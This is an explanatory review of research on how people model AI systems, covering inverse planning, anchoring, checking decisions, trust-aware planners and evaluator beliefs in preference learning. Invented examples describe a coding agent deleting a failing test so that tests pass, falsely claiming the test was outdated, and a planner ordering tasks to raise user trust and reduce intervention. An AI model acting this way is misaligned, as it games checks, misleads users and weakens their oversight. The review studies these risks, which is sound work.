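The analysis of the software agent also assumes that people consider only trajectories that would have produced exactly what they saw, so it can't represent some ordinary mistakes. For example, someone who reads every line of a flawed mathematical proof has seen the whole trajectory, so only one trajectory fits. Under the model, that reader must know exactly what happened and can't mistakenly believe that the proof is correct.

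Lang and Forré's vector of believed feature strengths, a list of numbers with one for each property the person cares about, can express that mistake. In an invented example, a user who has read an agent's change to a program might rate it 0.9 for correctness, 0.8 for security and 1.0 for leaving the tests intact, when an expert would rate it 0.3, 0.8 and 0. The user's list can differ from the expert's even if both have seen everything the agent did. The list is also short enough to ask about in a survey.

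A short list of feature values leaves out some of what a user believes, however. A value of 0.5 for "correct" could mean that the user is sure that half the change works, or that the user has no idea whether any of it does. The list also cannot express the belief that the agent either fixed the fault or deleted the test, but not both. Someone also has to choose the features, and Lang and Forré acknowledge that researchers do not have an explicit specification of the ones people use.

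### Working back from actions to goals and beliefs

If a colleague takes an umbrella on a sunny morning, she may expect rain. Inverse planning turns this everyday use of theory of mind into a calculation. Planning goes from goals and beliefs to actions, and inverse planning goes back from the actions to the goals and beliefs that would make sense of them. By Bayes' rule,

P(goal, belief | actions) = P(actions | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief) / P(actions).

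P(goal, belief) is how likely the observer thought the combination was before seeing the actions. P(actions | goal, belief) is how likely an agent with that goal and belief would be to act this way. P(actions) is the sum of the numerator over all combinations of goal and belief, which makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1. The "belief" in the formula is what the observer thinks the agent believes, while the observer's own belief about the agent is the whole set of probabilities the formula produces.

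The observer also needs some expectation of how agents choose. The usual assumption is a version of the softmax choice rule with costs in place of scores:

P(action | goal, belief) is proportional to exp(−β × expected cost of reaching the goal after that action).

The higher β is, the more reliably the agent takes what it believes is the cheapest route.

Suppose a user sees a coding agent delete a failing test. The user thinks the agent is trying either to make the program correct or just to make the tests pass, and that it believes the test is either outdated or sound. Before seeing the deletion, the user gave an 80% chance that the agent was trying to make the program correct and, independently, a 20% chance that it believed the test was outdated. The numbers in the table are invented.

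| Agent's goal | Agent's belief about the test | Probability before | Chance of deleting it | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct program | Outdated | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Correct program | Sound | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Passing tests | Outdated | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Passing tests | Sound | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

After the agent deletes the test, the user's belief that its goal is correctness falls from 80% to 51%, and their belief that it thought the test was outdated rises from 20% to 56%. Both beliefs change because a bad goal and an innocent misunderstanding would each explain the deletion. If the user also read a claim from the agent that the test was outdated, they might settle on the innocent explanation, even if the claim was false.

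When more actions follow, the probabilities after one observation become the starting probabilities for the next. Zhang, Wu and Jokinen (2024), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Theory of Mind Across Time*, tested this with pictures of a robot travelling to one of two charging stations. In one series, the robot kept going to the red station, but the red station was always closer, so these trips were weak evidence of which it preferred. The last picture showed that it preferred the blue one. The calculation matched people's average ratings well (R² = 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match) without being fitted to them, although it was more cautious than people. The study had only ten participants.

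### The maze experiment

*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test of inverse planning. Its model, LaBToM, estimates how plausible people will find a sentence about what an agent believes. The experiment tests how people attribute beliefs to an animated player in a maze, not to a deployed AI product.

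In the animations, the player tries to reach one of four gems. Locked doors block some of the gems, and the keys may be in closed boxes. Viewers don't know which gem the player wants or where it thinks the keys are. First, 42 people described the player's beliefs in their own words, producing 469 usable sentences. Two other groups, of 94 and 104 people, then rated how likely some of these sentences were to be true at several moments in each animation. One group rated sentences about the player's current beliefs, and the other rated sentences about its initial beliefs.

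LaBToM uses a language model to translate each sentence into a statement about probabilities. For example, "the player believes the key is in box 1" is translated as "the player thinks this is at least 75% likely". The threshold is 20% for "might" and 95% for "certain". LaBToM then uses inverse planning to estimate the player's goal and beliefs from its movements, and calculates how well the evidence supports the statement.

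In one maze, the player walks away from box 3, opens box 2, finds it empty and heads back towards box 3. When the player first walked away, people found it fairly plausible that the player believed box 3 was empty. When the player turned back, they rated this less plausible. Their ratings fell less for the claim that the player had believed this at the start, since the player might have changed its mind, or might only have thought box 2 was a better choice. LaBToM's ratings changed in the same way.

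Across all the rated sentences, LaBToM's scores correlated at 0.76 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. When Ying and colleagues tested simplified versions, the correlation fell to 0.40 for one in which the player just moves closer to its goal without planning to fetch keys, and to 0.10 for one in which the player already knows where every key is. To reproduce people's judgements, the model had to allow for an agent that plans and can be wrong. GPT-4o, a leading language model in 2024, reached 0.52, but this is weak evidence about current models.

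The researchers chose the thresholds and β to maximise the match with these same ratings, so 0.76 measures how well LaBToM can fit people's judgements more than how well it would predict new ones. In a separate check on all 469 sentences, LaBToM scored a sentence higher in the animation it was written for than in others with the same maze layout about 70% of the time. In many of the misses, the sentence was plausible in either animation.

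The same calculation would be hard to apply to a coding agent. LaBToM considers every combination of goal and starting belief. The starting beliefs come from a coarse grid, built by distributing three equal portions of probability among the possible situations. Ten possible situations give 220 starting beliefs, and a thousand give about 167 million. A coding project has far more than a thousand possible states. Users may also not see the agent as having goals. Someone who thinks of it as a fancy search tool will not explain a deleted test in terms of the agent's goals.

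### When the order of evidence matters

Under the Beta rule, the order of successes and failures makes no difference. Starting from Beta(8,2), three successes and three failures give Beta(11,5) in any order. People may instead anchor on their first impressions, giving them too much weight.

*Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of anchoring among 110 university students. Using an AI tool that searched cooking videos for particular actions and objects, the students had to decide whether kitchen staff were following a list of rules, such as which boards to cut carrots on. Four of the rules involved things the tool recognised well, and four things it recognised badly. Some students started with the tool's strengths and others with its weaknesses.

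Students who saw the weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules. But they underestimated how accurate the tool was on the things it recognised well, and were less confident in those estimates. Students who saw the strengths first judged those strengths more accurately but made more mistakes, apparently because they relied on the tool too much. The order explained only about 4% to 6% of the variation in these results.

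Half the students also saw explanations of the tool's answers. The explanations did not remove the effect of order. Students predicted the tool's output correctly about 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing, but the explanations made them more confident in their predictions.

The experiment does not cleanly show that people break Bayes' rule, because the students chose their own searches. A student who lost faith in the tool early may have checked more videos by eye and so gathered different evidence. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) controlled what people saw. Across two studies, 713 participants looked at blurred photographs in which an AI had supposedly drawn a box around a face, and either confirmed the box or moved it.

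In the first study, everyone saw the same 40 images, with 60% of the boxes in the right place. The errors came mostly early for one group, mostly late for another, and evenly for a third. Order had only a small effect. On difficult images with misplaced boxes, people who saw most of the errors early agreed with the AI slightly less, with their boxes overlapping the AI's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in each of the other groups. The groups did not differ in how accurate or trustworthy they said the AI was. In the second study, people first saw either a better or a worse set of boxes, were told the AI had been updated, and then all saw the same new set. The quality of the first set did not affect how much they agreed with the AI afterwards.

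Given these results, it is risky to assume that anchoring is always strong. But the participants could usually find the face themselves, so they had less need to rely on a belief about the AI. Anchoring may matter more when people choose what to check and cannot easily judge the answer, as with the students and the cooking videos.

People may also give more weight to evidence that agrees with what they already think. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied people who saw explanations of an AI's predictions, including property experts estimating the listing prices of German apartments. The explanations changed people's understanding of the subject itself, but this learning showed confirmation bias, so misconceptions could persist and even accumulate.

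The next table shows how much the choice of rule can matter. The learners are all invented and start from 0.80. The anchored learner gives each outcome half the weight of the previous one. The biased learner counts a failure as half a failure. The fixed-step learner moves a fifth of the way towards 1 after each success and towards 0 after each failure.

| Learner | Three successes, then three failures | Three failures, then three successes |
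| --- | --- | --- |
| Beta rule, from Beta(8,2) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Anchored | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Biased towards success | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Fixed step | 0.46 | 0.70 |

More evidence corrects some of these learners but not others. If an agent succeeds half the time, the Beta learner's estimate will approach 0.50, but the biased learner's will settle near 0.67.

### Fitting the way people learn

A researcher can estimate a learning rule from behaviour instead of choosing one in advance. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) does this for people learning to control a robot. It describes a person's internal model of the robot with a few numbers, such as how strongly the robot responds to a command and whether it drifts to one side. A learning function takes the person's starting numbers and everything they have seen and done so far,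 and gives their next internal model.

The researchers used a neural network as the learning function, so they did not have to assume that people follow Bayes' rule. Because they could not observe anyone's internal model directly, they assumed that people usually choose actions that would work well if their current internal model were right. They then trained the network to make the observed actions as likely as possible. For example, someone who keeps steering too far left may believe that the robot drifts to the right.

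Tian and colleagues first tried the method on simulated people, whose internal models they knew. One kind of simulated learner adjusted its beliefs a little after every observation, and another ignored small surprises. As the network got better at predicting the learners' actions, its estimates of their internal models also improved. The researchers then had the robot arm use these estimates to teach. It had to keep intervening with learners who ignored small surprises, because those learners stopped learning once their errors became small.

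In the test with real people, 12 participants provided training data by guiding a robot arm with hand gestures. Ten others then controlled arms that drifted in one direction, both with and without the robot teaching them. The robot taught them by exaggerating its drift at the start so that they would notice it. Their commands were closer to ideal with teaching, but they did not report understanding the robot any better, so a survey alone would not have shown the improvement.

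This flexibility has drawbacks. The network needs a lot of data, and Tian and colleagues used it to learn an average pattern that may not fit a particular person. If someone steers badly because they do not plan ahead, researchers using the network may also infer a belief about the robot that the person never held. Asking people to predict the robot's next movement would help to distinguish bad choices from false beliefs.

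### Choosing a representation

Researchers should start with the simplest representation that can express the mistake they care about. A success probability cannot express the belief that a coding agent is unable to open ignored files, but an imagined policy can. If several representations can express the mistake, researchers can set aside some of each person's answers and see which representation predicts them best, as Kelly and colleagues did. The learning rule is a separate choice, and it is worth giving people the same evidence in two different orders before assuming the Beta rule.

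| Representation | Use it to find out | Data needed | Where it breaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success probability per task | Whether people expect the AI to succeed at a known task | A forecast for each task, and another after new evidence to measure firmness | People generalise between tasks |
| Ability and difficulty | What people will expect on tasks nobody asked them about | Many forecasts per person, on tasks of varied difficulty | The way the AI fails matters, as well as how often |
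| Imagined policy | What people think the AI will do next | Predicted actions in many situations | Most situations never come up in the survey |
| Probabilities over trajectories | What people suspect happened out of sight | A short list of possible episodes and a probability for each | Episodes are long, or people misjudge what they saw in full |
| Believed feature strengths | How good people think a piece of work is, and in what respects | A list of features and a rating for each | The list omits something people care about, or their uncertainty matters |
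| Inverse planning | What people think the AI wants and believes | The actions people saw, possible goals and beliefs, and ratings to check the result | There are too many possibilities, or people do not see the AI as having goals |

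## Predicting how people will react, and testing the prediction

To predict how someone will act on a belief about an AI, a researcher has to combine the belief with the person's goals and the downsides of each action. A programmer who thinks a coding agent has a 0.9 chance of success may accept its work unchecked on a script she will delete tomorrow, but check its work on a payment system.

### From a belief to an action

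In an invented case, a programmer loses 100 points whenever she accepts work that contains an error. Checking a piece of work costs her 10 points and catches every error. If she believes that the agent succeeds with probability p, she expects to lose 100 × (1 − p) points by accepting its work unchecked. Checking is cheaper when

100 × (1 − p) > 10,

which is true whenever p is below 0.9.

A programmer who believes the agent succeeds with probability 0.95 expects to lose 5 points by accepting the work and 10 by checking it, so she accepts it. If the agent's true success rate is 0.80, she loses an average of 20 points per item, when checking would have lost her only 10. Her choice follows sensibly from her belief, so advice about weighing costs would not help her. She needs a more accurate estimate of how often the agent fails.

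People do not switch from never checking to always checking at exactly 0.9. The softmax choice rule allows for this:

P(check) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (100 × (1 − p) − 10))).

100 × (1 − p) − 10 is the number of points she expects to save by checking. The sensitivity, s, plays the same part as β in inverse planning. The higher it is, the more reliably she takes the option that she thinks will lose fewer points. With s = 0.2, a belief of 0.95 gives a 27% chance of checking. Correcting the belief to 0.80 raises the chance to 88% and lowers her average loss from 17.3 points per item to 11.2.

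Putting an average belief into this rule can give the wrong forecast for a group. If half of a company's programmers believe 0.99 and the other half believe 0.71, their average belief is 0.85, for which the rule predicts that 73% will check. Applied to each half separately, it predicts that 14% of the first and 98% of the second will check, or 56% overall. The researcher therefore needs to know both the average belief and how much beliefs vary.

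The rule can also give the same forecast for different beliefs. A programmer who believes the success rate is 0.95 and loses 100 points per error has a 27% chance of checking. So does one who correctly believes it is 0.80 but loses only 25 points per error, because both expect to lose 5 points by accepting the work. Telling the second programmer the true success rate would not change their chance of checking. An experiment in which both lost the same number of points per error would distinguish the two beliefs.

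Checking rarely catches every error. If it catches only half, it saves 50 × (1 − p) points and is worthwhile only when p is below 0.8. A programmer who accepts everything may therefore doubt her own ability to find faults rather than think highly of the agent.

People also have goals that are easy to leave out of the rule. The students Pal and colleagues interviewed used AI they doubted, partly because it would not judge them. A researcher can account for this by adding points in favour of using the AI, but needs separate evidence of how many to add. Otherwise, the researcher could explain any behaviour by adjusting the points afterwards.

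### When the errors follow a pattern

Users often know more about an AI than its overall success rate. They may have noticed that it handles some kinds of case badly, and check only those. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how easily people learn such patterns.

Workers on Mechanical Turk played a game in which they judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object, and the worker could accept it or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The researchers had generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could not use any expertise and could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

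With these payoffs, accepting is worthwhile if the worker thinks Marvin has more than an 80% chance of being right. Suppose, as an invented example, that small circles make up 15% of the objects, and that Marvin is wrong about all of them and right about everything else. A worker who knows only that Marvin is right 85% of the time should accept every recommendation, and will earn an average of 1 cent per round. A worker who has noticed that Marvin is wrong about small circles can press the button for those and earn an average of 3.4 cents. If the errors were equally common but random, no worker could average more than 1 cent.

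In the real game, workers' choices came closer to the best possible ones as they played. Bansal and colleagues describe one worker whose Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The worker learned to override it on small red circles but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones, and acted as if colour made no difference only after several expensive mistakes. Another person may make the opposite mistake and distrust Marvin on every small shape. To predict either person's next choice, a researcher would need to know which rule that person currently believes, because Marvin makes the same pattern of errors for both.

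The researchers hired 25 workers for each version of the game. Workers scored higher when a single combination of features, such as red and square, accounted for all of Marvin's errors than when two combinations did. They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider. But for a given number of visible features, scores rose when the combination included more of them, because the errors became more specific.

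Random exceptions made the pattern harder to learn. In versions where Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the pattern and right about all the others, the share of workers making the best choice still rose over time. In another version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that did not, and the share stayed close to half.

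The payoffs may explain part of that last result. Marvin was right 85% of the time on objects outside the pattern, so accepting its answers for them earned only 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents in the versions without those errors. A worker who understood the pattern perfectly but hated losing 16 cents might have pressed the button every time. Because the researchers inferred beliefs from choices, they could not tell whether workers were avoiding losses or had misunderstood the pattern.

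They also removed the workers with the lowest quarter of scores, to exclude people who were not trying. This probably removed some people who tried and failed to find the pattern, which would make the patterns look easier to learn than they were. The paper shows the differences between versions in graphs but does not state effect sizes. There is little other evidence to compare it with. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

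Workers in the game learned immediately whether each choice was right. A programmer who accepts an agent's work unchecked may not learn of an error for months, so she can keep her estimate at 0.95 through many failures.

### When knowing more does not lead to more checking

In *From Use to Oversight*, the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues, participants who had learned how the writing assistant worked produced letters with more grammatical errors (Cohen's d = 0.67). Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The estimate is imprecise because each group had only 24 people, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 1.25.

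The researchers expected people who knew how the assistant worked to steer it more actively. They found no significant difference between the two groups in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, how many instructions they gave, or how much of the letter they wrote themselves. Ratings of the letters' relevance, clarity and tone did not differ significantly either. These results are only weak evidence that there was no effect, because a study with groups of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if d is about 0.8 or more.

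It is also unclear whether beliefs about the assistant's reliability caused the extra errors. The researchers had put errors in two of every five suggestions, and most participants in both groups noticed some. In interviews, participants said they accepted suggestions that sounded like their own writing or fitted the sentence they had started. Some may have cared more about finishing within the 20-minute limit than about grammar, a possibility that Rismani and colleagues also raise. A model that predicted acceptance only from how likely people thought a suggestion was to be correct would miss these other reasons.

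The groups also differed in other ways. The video that explained how the assistant worked lasted nearly nine minutes, and the other lasted four. Native English speakers made up 42% of the group that saw the longer video and 67% of the other group. The researchers found no sign that native language explained who accepted flawed suggestions, but it may have affected the number of errors in the finished letters, because participants wrote some of the text themselves.

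### When a large change in belief has a small effect

Pauketat and colleagues greatly changed participants' beliefs about an AI by describing it differently, but changed their other reactions much less. The AI was Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations and searches for information. In the first experiment, half of the 254 participants read that Corion could turn itself on at any time and act independently, and the other half read that it could not. In the second, 256 people read either that it had senses and emotions or that it did not. The table shows the effect of each description as Cohen's d.

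| What participants rated | Effect of describing Corion as autonomous | Effect of describing Corion as sentient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How autonomous Corion is | 3.20 | 1.64 |
| How sentient Corion is | 1.30 | 2.91 |
| Whether people should treat AIs well | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Whether fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Whether AI is harmful | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Support for bans on advanced AI | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 |

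One reason for the gap may be that the descriptions were about Corion, while the questions about harm, treatment and bans were about AIs in general. A person can accept that one fictional assistant is autonomous without changing their mind about the technology. The average effect across all measures was 0.70 for autonomy and 0.90 for sentience, but these averages include the beliefs about Corion, so they exaggerate how strongly people reacted in other ways.

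Some effects were inconsistent across experiments. Describing Corion as sentient raised support for bans in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and had no detectable effect in the fourth and largest, which had 1,451 participants. The researchers suggest that the news coverage after ChatGPT's release, or the explicit labels "autonomy" and "sentience" in the third experiment, may have caused the reversal. A researcher who had used only the second experiment to forecast this effect would have predicted the wrong direction for the third.

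In the fourth experiment, people who thought AI was more harmful also tended to support bans, with a correlation of 0.58. Describing Corion as autonomous made AI seem more harmful but did not detectably raise support for bans. This is only weak evidence that perceived harm has no effect on support, because the description raised perceived harm by only about 0.11 standard deviations. Even if the correlation were entirely due to perceived harm increasing support, support would rise by about 0.58 × 0.11 = 0.06 standard deviations, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

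### Planning with a hidden trust state

The checking rule predicts one decision at a time. When people work with an AI for longer, each result they see also affects their later decisions by making them more or less willing to leave the AI alone. An AI system can account for this when choosing its actions. Min Chen and colleagues developed a robot planner that treats the person's trust as a hidden state, which affects what happens but which the robot cannot observe. The general framework is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

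To use such a planner, designers have to specify the possible levels of trust, how likely a person at each level is to step in, how successes and failures change trust, and how good each outcome is for the person and the machine together. The planner estimates the current level of trust from what the person does, then compares possible sequences of actions, including their effects on trust.

Suppose a coding agent initially assigns a 50% probability to a user having high trust in it. Users with high trust let the agent work undisturbed 90% of the time, and users with low trust do so 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of high trust rises to 69% if the user lets the agent work, and falls to 14% if the user interrupts.

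Now suppose the agent has to do a small cleanup and a major repair, and the user will let it do the cleanup in any case. The repair is worth 10 points if the agent completes it and 4 if the user takes over. If the agent starts with the repair, there is a 65% chance that the user will let it work, so the expected value is 7.9 points. Doing the cleanup first may be better. If seeing it succeed raises half of the low-trust users to high trust, the chance that the user will let the agent do the repair rises to 77.5%, and the expected value to 8.65 points.

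More trust can also make the result worse. If the agent is bad at major repairs, so that its work is worth only 3 points, starting with the cleanup lowers the expected value from 3.35 to about 3.23 because fewer users take over. Designers therefore need to base the planner's reward on the joint result, not on how much people trust the system.

The planner depends on estimates of how trust changes, which are hard to check because nobody observes trust directly. In the model, "trust" means whatever makes people step in less often. A user might step in less often because she is tired. If the planner treated this as growing trust, it might start the most difficult job just when she was least likely to notice a mistake.

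### Testing predictions on new people and tasks

Researchers can usually find costs and a sensitivity that fit the decisions they have already seen, so a better test is whether the model predicts decisions they did not use to set those values.

Suppose 40 programmers each decide whether to check 25 pieces of an agent's work, which gives 1,000 decisions. If the researcher sets aside 200 decisions at random, almost every programmer will have some decisions in both sets. A model could then do well just by learning which programmers always check, which would not help it predict what a new programmer will do. Setting aside all the decisions of eight programmers avoids this problem. Kelly and colleagues tested their models on each person's last four sets of questions, which is an easier test because the models already had data about those people.

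A model that predicts new people's decisions on familiar tasks may still fail on a new task, so new tasks need a separate test. For example, the researcher could fit the model to every decision except those about changes to a database, then check whether it predicts those. It might fail because it gives too little weight to errors in a database.

The researcher then needs something to compare the model with. If programmers check 30% of the work, a model that predicts they will never check is right 70% of the time, so a high percentage of correct predictions may mean very little. The simplest useful comparison is the base rate, which here means forecasting a 0.3 chance of checking every time. The researcher should calculate this rate from the programmers used to fit the model, then use the Brier score to compare both forecasts on the remaining programmers.

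The best possible score also matters, because a model that predicts probabilities cannot score 0 even if its probabilities are exactly right. Suppose that half of the programmers believe 0.95 and half believe 0.80, and that their probabilities of checking are 27% and 88% respectively, as in the earlier example. Always forecasting the average, 57%, would give a Brier score of 0.244. Forecasting 27% and 88% for the right people would give 0.151. A score of 0.16 would therefore be good, because it is close to the best possible.

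A model that uses beliefs can beat the base rate even if the beliefs add nothing to its predictions. For example, the programmers who doubt the agent might all work on payment software, and those who believe in it might all work on prototypes. A model given only each person's project would then also score 0.151. The researcher should therefore fit a second model with the same information about costs, tasks and experience but none about beliefs. If adding beliefs does not improve its predictions for new people, there is little reason to measure beliefs for this purpose.

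Recording programmers' stated beliefs as well as their decisions helps researchers work out why a forecast failed. If the model estimates the beliefs correctly but predicts the wrong decisions, its costs, goals or choice rule are probably wrong. If it gets the beliefs wrong too, the researcher should first fix the part that represents or updates them.

### Changing only the belief

A correlation between belief and reaction does not show that the belief caused the reaction. A programmer may check an agent's work because she doubts it, but her doubt may also come from errors she found in earlier checks. Someone who only wants a forecast can often ignore the difference, but it matters to a company that hopes to change what programmers do by correcting their beliefs.

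In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) tried to change people's beliefs about a chatbot's motives without changing the chatbot. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people talked with a mental health support chatbot for about half an hour. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups and told one that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about users' well-being, and the third that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. About half of each group used a chatbot that ran on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The others used a version of ELIZA, a much simpler program from the 1960s that replies according to fixed rules.

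After the conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said what they thought its motive was. The researchers could therefore compare people by what they had heard or by what they ended up believing. The next table shows both comparisons, using averages from the supplement to *Influencing human–AI interaction*. Ratings run from 1 to 7, and each number is the "caring" group's average minus the "manipulative" group's.

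| Chatbot and rating | Groups based on what people heard | Groups based on what people believed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3: trustworthy | 1.32 | 2.79 |
| GPT-3: good at giving mental health advice | 0.94 | 2.60 |
| GPT-3: would recommend to a friend | 1.00 | 2.57 |
| ELIZA: trustworthy | −0.19 | 1.78 |
| ELIZA: good at giving mental health advice | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| ELIZA: would recommend to a friend | 0.07 | 1.07 |

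For GPT-3, the differences are more than twice as large when people are grouped by what they believed rather than by what they were told. For ELIZA, what people were told had no detectable effect on any of these ratings, but people who believed it cared still rated it higher. A good conversation may have led people both to believe afterwards that the chatbot cared and to rate it higher. This cannot explain the differences in the middle column, because the researchers decided at random what to tell people before the conversation began.

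The middle column does not give the exact effect of the belief, because many people did not believe what they were told. MIT News reports that 88% of the people told that the chatbot was caring believed it, but only 44% of those told that it was manipulative did. If a belief lowers a rating by 2 points and only half of a group accepts it, the group's average falls by 1 point. The effect of believing that the GPT-3 chatbot was caring instead of manipulative could therefore be larger than 1.32 points, even if 2.79 is an overestimate.

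The experiment also shows that a belief can change one reaction without changing another. Participants who heard that the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative rated its trustworthiness 3.81 on average, compared with 4.59 among those who heard that it had no motives. But the two groups rated its mental health advice almost the same, at 3.58 and 3.65. A researcher who predicted ratings of the advice from trust would have overestimated the effect of the warning.

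Pataranutaporn and colleagues could not hold other conditions constant once the conversations began. A person who expects a caring chatbot may write more warmly and receive warmer replies, so the belief changes the chatbot's behaviour. MIT News describes this as a feedback loop. The evidence for the loop is weaker than the evidence about ratings, because the supplement's graphs of how conversations developed group people by the motive they perceived. When people saw the GPT-3 chatbot as manipulative, their messages and its replies both became more negative, but the messages of people who saw it as caring did not become measurably more positive.

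Showing everyone the same recorded conversation would keep the chatbot's behaviour constant, but participants would no longer be using it themselves. People may also give the ratings they think the researchers want. The researchers could reduce this bias by measuring an action, such as whether people follow the chatbot's advice a week later.

A company could use a similar design to test the checking model. It would ask programmers how likely the coding agent is to succeed, then show a random half of them a record of 50 past tasks, 40 of which the agent completed successfully. The other half would see the same tasks without the results, so that both groups spent the same time thinking about the agent. The company could also tell people which kinds of case the AI gets wrong, as *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes. Both groups would then receive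 identical work, with the same burden of checking and the same penalty for missing an error.

The researcher should ask the programmers for their beliefs again before comparing their behaviour with the prediction. Suppose the record lowers the average programmer's belief from 0.95 to only 0.88. The rule then predicts a 60% chance of checking, not 88%. If about 60% of them check, the rule predicted well and the record was less convincing than the company hoped. If their beliefs fall to 0.80 and only 30% check, the rule is wrong, perhaps because they lose more than 10 points by checking.

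The smaller the expected change, the more people the experiment needs. If each programmer makes one decision, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 27% to 60% requires about 32 programmers in each group, and a rise from 27% to 35% requires about 520. Having each programmer make 25 decisions would reduce these numbers, but by much less than a factor of 25, because the same person tends to make similar decisions.

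## How beliefs about an AI's abilities shape the preferences people give it

Evaluators who train an AI also act on what they believe about its abilities. Suppose an evaluator compares two clips of a self-driving car, one where it takes a short road along the edge of a cliff and one where it takes a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the car never slips and much worse if it sometimes does, so the evaluator's choice may depend on how well they think the car drives. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that a false belief about ability can harm training. This evaluator may have seen both clips correctly, unlike the evaluators who mistook a hovering robot hand for a grasping one.

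To learn from an evaluator's choice between clips, a developer has to assume what the evaluator was judging. The evaluator may have been judging the reward shown in each clip, how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible, or how good the behaviour would be for an AI with the abilities the evaluator imagines.

### Reward shown and regret

Christiano and colleagues' formula adds up the scores of everything that happens in a clip, a sum called the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that this sum ignores where the clip starts and ends. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and stops just before the crash, while the other shows a car escaping an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened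 yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

Partial return can also leave the goal of a task undetermined. An AI that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its destination should get there quickly, while one that gains 1 point for every step should never arrive. But for clips of equal length, switching from one scoring to the other adds the same amount to both clips' scores, so the predicted choices do not change. A developer who relies on partial return could not tell from those choices whether the evaluator wants the AI to arrive.

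Knox and colleagues propose that people judge regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Calculating regret requires three quantities from reinforcement learning. The value of a situation, V, is the total reward an AI can expect from there onwards if it follows a given policy. The Q-value of an action is the total it can expect if it takes that action first and then follows the policy. The advantage of the action is the difference:

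advantage = Q(situation, action) − V(situation).

Under the best possible policy, no action has an advantage above 0, because nothing beats what that policy would do. A clip's regret is the sum of these shortfalls, with the sign reversed. If chance plays no part, this is the same as

regret = value at the start − (reward in the clip + value at the end).

For example, suppose a scrape scores −5 points and a crash scores −100. The best possible outcome for the escaping car from its starting position is a scrape, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. The other car starts out safe and ends up certain to crash, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. An evaluator who judges by regret will choose the escape.

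Knox and colleagues tested both accounts on 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The participants compared short clips of a delivery van on a grid of roads, where reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move usually cost a dollar or two. They had learned these amounts and practised driving the van beforehand. The regret formula predicted their answers better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people chose. Regret still leaves most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

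The regret account assumes that evaluators can recognise the best behaviour. Knox and colleagues expect this to be less true where people have less expertise. The account also assumes that evaluators judge each action as if the AI will behave perfectly afterwards. The van experiment could not really test this assumption, because someone who imagined a competent but imperfect van would usually have made the same choices.

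### Judging what this AI could do

Dandekar and colleagues replace the best possible policy with the policy that the evaluator imagines the AI will follow after training. Their formula is the softmax choice rule applied to advantages:

P(evaluator chooses A) = exp(α × advantage of A) / (exp(α × advantage of A) + exp(α × advantage of B)).

The advantage of a clip is the sum of the advantages of its actions under the policy the evaluator imagines. α is the sensitivity, as in the earlier choice rules. If the evaluator imagines a perfect AI, the formula becomes the regret formula.

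They illustrate the difference with an AI that can take a safe action or a risky one. The safe action leads to an outcome worth 0. The risky action leads to a situation where the AI then either wins or loses. Each clip shows only the first action and stops before the outcome. In an invented version, winning pays 10 points and losing costs 10, and points that arrive one step later count for 0.9 of their face value (a "discount" of 0.9). An evaluator who believes that the AI loses 20% of the time gives the risky action a Q-value of

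0.9 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) = 5.4.

An evaluator who believes it loses 70% of the time gives it a Q-value of 0.9 × (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10) = −3.6. The safe action has a Q-value of 0 for both evaluators. The two clips start from the same situation, so V cancels out and only the difference between the Q-values matters. The table shows what each account predicts when α is 1.

| What the evaluator judges | Risky clip minus safe clip | Chance of choosing the risky clip |
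| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward shown | 0 | 50% |
| Regret, which assumes the AI always wins | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| Advantage, believing the AI loses 20% of the time | 5.4 | 99.6% |
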